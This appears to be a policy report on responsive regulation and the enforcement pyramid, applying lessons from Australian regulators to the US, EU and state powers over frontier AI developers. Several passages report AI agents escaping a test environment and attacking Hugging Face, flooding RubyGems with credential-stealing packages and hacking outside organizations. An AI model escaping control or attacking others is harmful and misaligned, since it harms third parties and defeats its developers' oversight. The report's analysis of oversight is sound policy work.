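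In *Final Report*, Hayne (2019) blamed ASIC's culture, in which officials who discovered misconduct tended to ask first how they could resolve it by agreement. Hayne thought they should ask "Why not litigate?" and go to court unless doing so would be against the public interest. This view was consistent with the enforcement pyramid. Hayne wrote that the pyramid itself calls for the strongest response when large companies commit serious breaches, "and that is what has been missing".

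For example, ASIC accused the insurer AAI of misleading advertising. AAI denied this but paid four infringement notices, small penalties that settle a matter without a trial. The penalties totalled A$43,200, or 0.01 per cent of the A$426 million in premiums AAI collected on those policies that year. An executive told the commission that the company's general view was to pay the penalty and move on.

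Firms also charged customers for financial advice that they never provided. ASIC announced an investigation in April 2015 and published a report in 2016. It accepted formal promises from two of the largest banks in April 2018, days before the royal commission first heard evidence on the subject, and took two other companies to court that September. Hayne found that some firms may have kept charging the fees until the commission examined them in public.

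ASIC had intermediate sanctions. Australia had introduced civil penalties partly to give ASIC a graded set of responses, and the number of civil penalty provisions in the main companies statute rose from 50 in 2015 to 72 in late 2018. Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, had already found that these penalties fitted the enforcement pyramid in theory but that ASIC did not use them that way in practice. Adding intermediate sanctions achieves little if officials prefer to use the mildest ones.

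Hayne considered giving the decision to sue to a separate agency, so that the officials who dealt with the banks every day would not also decide whether to take them to court. He did not recommend this because taking such an important tool away from ASIC might have side effects and because ASIC had accepted that it had to change. ASIC (2019) responded that it had adopted the "why not litigate?" approach.

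A royal commission examines misconduct that has come to light, so Hayne's evidence cannot show how often negotiation succeeded or how much better litigation would have worked.

### Do firms respond as the theory predicts?

Researchers have rarely tested responsive regulation as a whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tried to do so with Australian firms that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had investigated. They measured how the firms thought the agency had reacted to them, and how the firms had reacted in turn, throughout the investigation.

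They tested the tit-for-tat version of the theory alongside a restorative version, in which the agency tries to get the firm to accept responsibility and repair the harm. In one well-known restorative case, an insurance company's agents had misled Indigenous Australians. Senior executives travelled to remote communities to meet the victims, apologized publicly and paid generous compensation.

Nielsen and Parker found little evidence of tit-for-tat enforcement. Where it did happen, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behavior, but it did not change their attitudes. Restorative enforcement had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behavior. Because tit-for-tat was so rare, the study provides little evidence about how well it would work if an agency used it consistently. The results also depend on firms' own accounts of how the agency treated them.

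In a survey of 999 large Australian firms, Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* found better compliance among the minority that saw the ACCC as both strong and fair.

### The compliance trap

Tough enforcement can fail because the firms facing it do not believe they have done anything very wrong. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, studied this problem in the ACCC's campaign against cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. She drew on 83 interviews with officials, lawyers and business people, and examined in detail four cases that ACCC staff regarded as major successes. Any problem that appeared even in those cases was probably common.

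The fines in these cases were too small to deter. The electrical transformer cartel's estimated profits were more than twice its penalties, and the fire protection cartel's were more than 50 times its penalties. But many of the fire protection companies were too small to pay much more, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap.

The ACCC compensated by making the investigation itself unpleasant. It publicized its cases, pursued individual managers as well as companies, and required firms to set up compliance programmes with independent audits. The ACCC first suggested A$23 million to the freight company TNT, which settled in a single afternoon for A$6 million. An insider told Parker that bad publicity may have been a bigger reason to settle than litigation costs, and that the distraction for managers cost the company far more than its lawyers did.

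With this approach, the ACCC settled most of its cartel cases between 1997 and 2003 and won nearly all of the rest. But the approach relied on presenting cartels as immoral, and many executives disagreed. TNT said it had settled for purely commercial reasons and accepted no guilt. The head of a transformer company, who had cooperated from the first day, told Parker he had joined the cartel to keep his factory open and save jobs. He objected when the ACCC's chair, Allan Fels, suggested that the cartel had driven up electricity prices.

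Large companies took their complaints to ministers, including the prime minister. The government gave Fels a final term of three years and eight months instead of the usual five years. It did not reappoint his deputy, whose post stayed empty for three years. Parker saw these decisions as signs that business lobbying had worked, though she could only infer the government's motives.

Parker called this the compliance trap. A regulator without political support can go easy on firms and change very little, or press them hard until they persuade politicians to weaken it. No enforcement technique solves this problem, because the underlying dispute is about whether the conduct is wrong. Parker still wanted the ACCC to have criminal penalties, mainly because they would signal that society took cartels seriously. She also thought regulators should refuse to settle with firms that admit an offence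 only for the purposes of the case and deny it afterwards.

Her study covers one agency and one type of offence, and interviews can't measure how much resentment reduced later compliance. Many of the lawyers she interviewed thought their clients would obey the law after a case despite having become hostile to the ACCC. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* divides the underlying problem into three parts: people may disagree with a rule, reject the authority of whoever made it, or think the law blames someone who is not morally at fault. Any of these could make a severe sanction a political liability for the agency that uses it.

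### When a regulator cannot escalate alone

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that the enforcement pyramid focuses too much on the firm's behaviour and too little on the regulator's own situation. An agency's next step also depends on its budget, its legal powers and the other bodies it has to work with. It has to detect a breach before it can respond, and it has to check whether its methods are working and change them if they aren't. On this view, ASIC's failure had as much to do with the institution itself as with the sanctions available to it.

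Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reports that officials who use tit-for-tat need guidance or training because the extra discretion may otherwise lead them to treat similar firms differently or show favouritism. The post draws on *Responsive regulation in practice*, a review of academic research since 1992. Inconsistent treatment also weakens the threat of escalation, since firms can't predict what will happen if they refuse to comply.

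In his paper on developing economies, Braithwaite proposed that agencies lacking resources or powers escalate by adding partners. The agency first leaves the firm to regulate itself. If that fails, it brings in another organization with some influence over the firm, such as a professional body or a campaign group, and keeps adding more until the firm changes its behavior. The pressure rises at each step even though the state's own sanctions stay the same. A chapter of Braithwaite's *Regulatory Capitalism* discusses the related criticism that responsive regulation gives the state too central a role when power is spread across many organizations.

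Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that third parties should always take part in regulation, because money will eventually capture and corrupt it if only the state and business are involved. The ACCC's cartel work shows how partners can help even a fairly strong agency. Its cases pushed some industry associations to teach their members about competition law, and the compliance programmes it demanded led companies to have staff whose job was to prevent another offence.

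For frontier AI, the most useful partners would probably be cloud providers, large customers, investors and insurers. A large customer could refuse to buy a model until an outside auditor had checked it, and investors could make new funding depend on the same audit. A cloud provider could apply the most pressure. If it cut off a developer that rents its computers, the developer could not train or run large models, which would come close to a shutdown without any order from the state.

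But a regulator could not count on these partners. Some of the largest cloud companies have invested in frontier developers or build competing models, so they may be reluctant to act, or may act for the wrong reasons. A developer with its own data centres would have less to fear from them. Private pressure also lacks the safeguards that the 1992 book recommended for severe sanctions, because a company that loses its cloud contract may be unable to challenge the regulator's reasons in an independent court.

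### Lessons for frontier AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and any one of them could damage the reputation of the rest. Peer pressure might therefore achieve more than it did among chemical firms. But American nuclear companies competed with each other much less than AI developers do, so they had little to lose by sharing safety lessons or accepting criticism from their peers. A frontier developer warned by its rivals might suspect them of trying to slow it down. Like Australia's major banks, frontier developers are also rich enough to fight a long case and important enough for an agency to prefer a quiet settlement.

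King and Lenox could study whether self-regulation worked under Responsible Care because factories had to report their emissions every year, but the harms that AI safety frameworks address are rare and severe. If the main risk is a catastrophe that may not happen for many years under either strict or lax rules, a clean record is weak evidence that self-regulation is working. Officials would have to look for earlier signs of trouble, such as skipped tests or safeguards that fail under attack. The NRC acted on early signs of trouble at Peach Bottom when it shut the reactors because of how people were running them. A regulator that had to prove serious harm before using a sanction could not act that early.

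An AI regulator would also begin with almost no enforcement history. The ACCC and its predecessor had a poor record in cartel cases before 1993. Then two early victories with record penalties gave the agency a reputation for invincibility, and most later defendants settled. A new AI regulator's first major case could matter as much, and the compliance trap is a reason to choose it carefully. Many breaches of AI safety rules would involve late paperwork or unfinished tests, with no identifiable victim, and the agency could lose political support if it punished one of them severely. A developer that had lied to officials about its test results would be a better first target, because few people would defend it.

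## What American regulators can do to a frontier developer today

American officials can ask frontier developers to cooperate, demand documents from them, fine them under state law and take them to court. No regulator can suspend or revoke a frontier developer's licence, because no American statute requires one.

### Voluntary testing and official requests

The mildest tools are largely federal. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The relevant section of the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration reportedly finalized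 the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what developers have agreed to or what happens if they break the agreement.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on developers' cooperation. It can test the capabilities of models that developers provide and recommend fixes, but it would need Congress to give it the power to demand access to a model, fine a developer that refuses or delay a release.

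Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the vetting is "voluntary" in name only. He calls it de facto licensing, meaning government approval that companies treat as necessary before release although no statute requires it. His main evidence is that the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline in June, and that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order's disclaimer does not rule this out, because it covers only what that section authorizes and leaves powers under other statutes unchanged. If Conner is right, persuasion is working much as Ayres and Braithwaite expected, but the sanction behind it comes from a law Congress wrote for a different purpose.

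State officials also start with requests and warnings. In January 2026, California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualized images its chatbot had produced (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). By sending such a letter, an attorney general imposes no penalty but warns the company that a lawsuit may follow.

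### State laws that hold developers to their own rules

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models, but as of December 2026 only California can enforce its law. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), and its duties begin in stages from January 2027.

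All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

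The table draws on the statutes and on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
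| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to order a halt to development or deployment | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act |

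These laws resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but under SB 53 no official approves a company's framework or can reject it as too weak (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that wants to weaken its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where California's says "approaches".

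Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028. Auditors with no financial stake in the developer will see its unredacted documents and report whether it has substantially complied with the law. They will check whether the developer follows its framework, but the framework may be too weak. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

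The penalty sections in all three laws also mention only large frontier developers. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore ignore these duties without risking a fine under those laws.

### A registration rule that looks like a licence

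Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from January no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is almost like licensing. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that the state's Senate passed contains the same rule.

The statement that the New York act requires a developer to file lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act gives officials no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, or to withdraw one later. A company that operates without a statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York's attorney general might be able to go further under an older statute, which lets the office ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law. But the developer could presumably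 end such a case by filing the statement.

The office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act can write new rules, and could use them to require more reporting, for example after a critical incident. Nothing in the act indicates that the office could use its rulemaking authority to give itself the power to stop a model.

### What the maximum fine would cost

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 40 minutes of that revenue. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois equals about two hours, and New York's penalty for a full year of unregistered operation equals about 15 minutes. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer would take in $1 million of revenue in less than 18 hours.

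California's legislators considered a maximum penalty of $10 million but cut it to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Even $10 million would have been less than seven hours of OpenAI's revenue.

These limits apply to each violation, and it is unclear how courts will count violations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing breach at $1 million a day, so an attorney general could perhaps claim for several violations at once. That might increase the total fine in a serious case, but the fine would have to be many times larger to deter a profitable breach. In the earlier invented example, where the developer gains $200 million and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, California would have to prove 400 separate violations for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

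There is little enforcement history. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. No penalty appears to have followed.

### How California escalated against OpenAI

The first serious test of the state's powers came in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

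SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law requires a report on a new model only when a developer releases it, and these models were still experimental. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, Scott Wiener, said not covering the hack was a mistake.

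In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had earlier opposed the law. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the attack, but the new rules would also bind its competitors.

Officials meanwhile turned to older laws. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. On 16 November it sued OpenAI under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing, without proper safeguards, models it knew were dangerous.

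This sequence looks like an enforcement pyramid in use, although it is unclear whether California sued because OpenAI had failed to cooperate or because the incident was so serious. The state is seeking penalties and an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to stop or change its conduct. SB 53 does not itself authorize injunctions against unsafe development, but it preserves remedies under other laws. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general seek such an injunction directly.

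An injunction is therefore the closest state officials have to an apex sanction. To get one, they have to persuade a judge that the developer broke a law, which may not mention AI. As of early December, California's case was less than three weeks old.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have blocked much of state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would still need Congress or the courts to remove these laws.

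A narrower proposal from 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives called the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. General laws would still apply, so a public-nuisance suit like California's could probably continue. The draft would also create federal fines and allow injunctions, so a developer could face a stronger sanction than under the state laws it would block. A bill that only removed those laws would leave no comparable sanction.

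SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of its own. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the state law. California's fines could therefore enforce federal guidance that has no penalty of its own, but they would disappear if Congress preempted the act.

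The prospect of preemption can weaken these laws even if Congress never acts. A developer that thinks Congress will soon suspend the state laws expects to play few more rounds of Scholz's game with state officials, so it has less reason to build a good relationship with them or spend money preparing for an audit in 2028.

### The case for disclosure and small fines

Supporters of these laws can argue that modest sanctions suit a field where nobody yet knows which safety rules work. Officials who had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release might block a harmless one or approve a dangerous one. Disclosure lets them learn from developers first. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without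 adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was reasonable, because a developer could not easily have known in advance where an "unreasonable" risk began. The amended act relies on disclosure instead.

A dishonest developer also risks more than these fines. Once a company has to publish claims about safety, a false claim may also break consumer-protection law, and a company that misleads its investors may face securities lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer-protection statute and other laws, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Courts may not count violations that way, but the possibility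 gives companies a stronger reason to tell the truth than SB 53's $1 million fine does.

This argument is much stronger when a developer lies than when it is reckless. A developer that admits its safeguards are weak and releases its model anyway has not deceived anyone. It could also have rewritten its framework beforehand so that the release broke no promise. SB 53 excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception is fair, but it means the ban may not reach a company that has sincerely misjudged its own model, even though a regulator may need to stop that company.

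The July attack also counts against the view that disclosure should come first, because the only disclosure law in force did not require OpenAI to disclose it. Legislators could fix that by widening the law's definition of an incident, without creating a shutdown power.

### Which layers are filled

The table compares Ayres and Braithwaite's example of a pyramid with what American officials can do in December 2026, leaving aside export law.

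| Layer | What American officials have |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Voluntary federal testing and informal requests from states |
| Warning | Cease-and-desist letters, with subpoenas to obtain evidence |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California; New York and Illinois follow later; separate penalties under general laws |
| Criminal prosecution | No crime specific to breaking a safety framework; general laws such as those against fraud still apply |
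| Temporary shutdown | No AI statute, but a court might order one under general law |
| Permanent loss of permission to operate | None, because developers need no licence |

American regulators have many mild measures they can use against a frontier developer, but the only severe sanction is whatever a court might be willing to order. Between a fine equal to an hour or two of revenue and an injunction that could halt a company's work, AI law provides no penalty that a large developer would find painful. General laws partly fill that gap when a company has deceived people or caused harm, but they are less useful when it has quietly skipped a test and nothing has gone wrong yet.

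## Powers to take a model off the market in the European Union and China

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission has been able to tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model since 2 August 2026. American regulators lack this power. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A developer therefore deals with one European regulator instead of 27 national ones.

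The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

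### The steps from dialogue to recall

The European Commission describes informal talks with developers about compliance as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. The table lists those powers in the order they appear in the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Legal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | None for documents the Act already requires; anything else must be "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
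| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so | The information received is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93(1)(a) | Tell the developer to meet its basic duties, such as documentation | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(1)(b) | Tell the developer to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
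| 93(1)(c) | Tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(3) | Make a developer's promises legally binding | The developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules, gave bad information, refused access or ignored a requested measure |

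A request under Article 91 must set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can see. Officials can also make the developer stop logging what they do with the model.

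Oddly, Article 93 sets the weakest condition for its harshest measure. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can tell a developer to reduce a risk, but to have the model withdrawn it needs only to find this "necessary and appropriate". EU courts require any such measure to be proportionate, so in practice the Commission would probably need strong evidence. The Act defines "withdraw" and "recall" only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. For a model, a withdrawal would presumably stop new supply, while a recall would also reach existing customers.

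If there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence. This power may be vulnerable in court. The regulation's legal basis is two articles of the Act that require detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that the Commission used them to give itself a new power.

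### Fines of up to eleven days' revenue

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue. For OpenAI, it would be roughly $390 million based on 2025 revenue, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns little could therefore face a fine in Europe that is large relative to its revenue, even though it would escape the main fines in the American state laws.

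Even the maximum fine may not deter a very profitable breach. In the earlier invented example, the company gains $200 million and has a 50 per cent chance of being detected. If the Commission imposed the maximum fine on a company of OpenAI's size every time it detected the breach, the expected penalty would be $195 million, slightly less than the gain.

If a developer refuses to withdraw its model, the Act's stated penalty is again a fine, under Article 101. If a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from the EU, leaving the European market would cost it about $217 million a month at 2025 levels. Within two months, obeying would cost more than the largest single fine for refusing. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company obeys, but sets no rate for them. A company that wants to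 sell to European governments and banks seems unlikely to defy the Commission openly. Still, the Commission has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator's power to keep a reactor switched off.

This may be why journalists disagree about which measure is at the top. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the sharpest tool in the Act, whereas Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes fines as the last resort.

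### How closely the Act follows the enforcement pyramid

Christoph says the Commission's powers over information, evaluations and corrective measures are designed to escalate in sequence. The Act also lets developers ease this pressure by offering to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, but it can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because the company designs the remedy and the state enforces it. It also carries the risk that Hayne found at ASIC, where officials accepted promises from banks and the misconduct may have continued. Christoph warns that developers will notice if the first promises the Commission accepts are vague.

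Cooperative developers also get better treatment. The Commission helped produce a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to Christoph, the Commission has promised companies that sign the code "increased trust" and told others to expect more requests for information. Scholz thought regulators had to create this kind of difference in treatment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

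The Act nevertheless departs from Ayres and Braithwaite's example because Europe has no licensing system for models. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, but it doesn't need permission to train or release it. The Commission therefore has to find a problem and justify intervening, whereas under a licensing system the company would have to show that it deserves to continue. The Act also lets the Commission skip steps, since it "may" hold a dialogue before requesting a measure but doesn't have to.

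A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU. The developer could keep training the model, use it internally and sell it in the United States. Withdrawal would be enough if the danger came from how Europeans were using the model, but it would do little to contain a model that might escape its developer's control.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act essentially covers models placed on the EU market, and its application to models that a developer uses only internally is less certain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that a developer planning to sell a model in Europe must comply from the start of development, even if the Commission can't enforce the rules until the launch. But this argument wouldn't cover a model that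 the developer never intends to sell.

OpenAI said it had not intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. The Commission has a better claim to jurisdiction over that incident because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public while the incident was under way. A similar attack involving only internal models might fall outside the Act.

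The Commission may also not hear about such incidents. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but its definition was written for finished products. It includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, which probably means physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A regulator that relies on developers to report such incidents could seldom have a case in which to use a sanction, even a strong one.

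### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model developers, describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

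Many of these requests were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside testers, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

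On 11 September, when a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not say that the Commission was considering a recall. Such a public reminder is very easy for a regulator to issue, and it resembles the "raised eyebrows" of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal.

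The Commission then appears to have escalated by one step. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on the Euronews report. Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests to developers of the most advanced models but did not name the companies. If the report is right, the Commission began as responsive regulation should, by making a legal demand after a voluntary approach had failed.

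By early December, the Commission did not appear to have gone further by demanding a withdrawal or imposing a fine under these rules.

### Whether developers have reason to fear a recall

Regnier said in September that the AI Act was "fully enforced". This is true in that the Commission can now use all its powers over general-purpose models, although the Act gives models on the market before 2 August 2025 another year to comply. Critics care more about whether the Commission will use those powers. Before they took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's president that the whole system's credibility depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In the first four months, the Commission has mostly asked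 questions.

That is not yet a sign of weakness, because the Commission needs information before it can decide what to do, and a regulator that began with a recall would skip the lower levels of its own enforcement pyramid. The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it will move slowly. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs those platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. It did not fine X until December 2025, almost two years after the case began, when it imposed a fine of €120 million. A developer that expects a similar pace would give the threat little weight, since two years covers several generations of models.

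Expertise is a more serious constraint. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that 36 people worked in the unit responsible for evaluations. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the office. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts. A few dozen people could investigate one or two developers properly, but they would find it hard to evaluate every new frontier model before its successor arrived. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

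The Commission's staff would have to build a case that would hold up in court. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers can also challenge a withdrawal, but an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the model could stay off the market during the appeal. The prospect of review may therefore make the Commission more careful while leaving its threat credible.

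American trade pressure could matter more than the courts. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, so the United States would direct its tariff threats at the same institution that would order a recall. This is a version of Parker's compliance trap, in which companies that resent a regulator persuade politicians to weaken it. The Google case suggests that the Commission will fine a large American company despite the pressure, but excluding a leading American model from Europe would provoke the United States more.

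European users and governments also depend on these models. A document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes frontier capabilities as "mainly developed outside" the EU. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, before August, the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. Regnier said at the time that the new powers would secure access if needed. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The approaching powers may have helped persuade Anthropic, though it could have agreed for other reasons. A recall could take such a model away from European companies that use it to find their own security flaws, while attackers elsewhere kept their access.

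The threat is probably most believable in a narrow set of cases, where the Commission would restrict one dangerous feature or delay a new model that few Europeans rely on yet. Either would be much less disruptive than recalling a model already in use across the economy. Developers care about launch dates, so even a delay of a few weeks could hurt them.

### China's registration system

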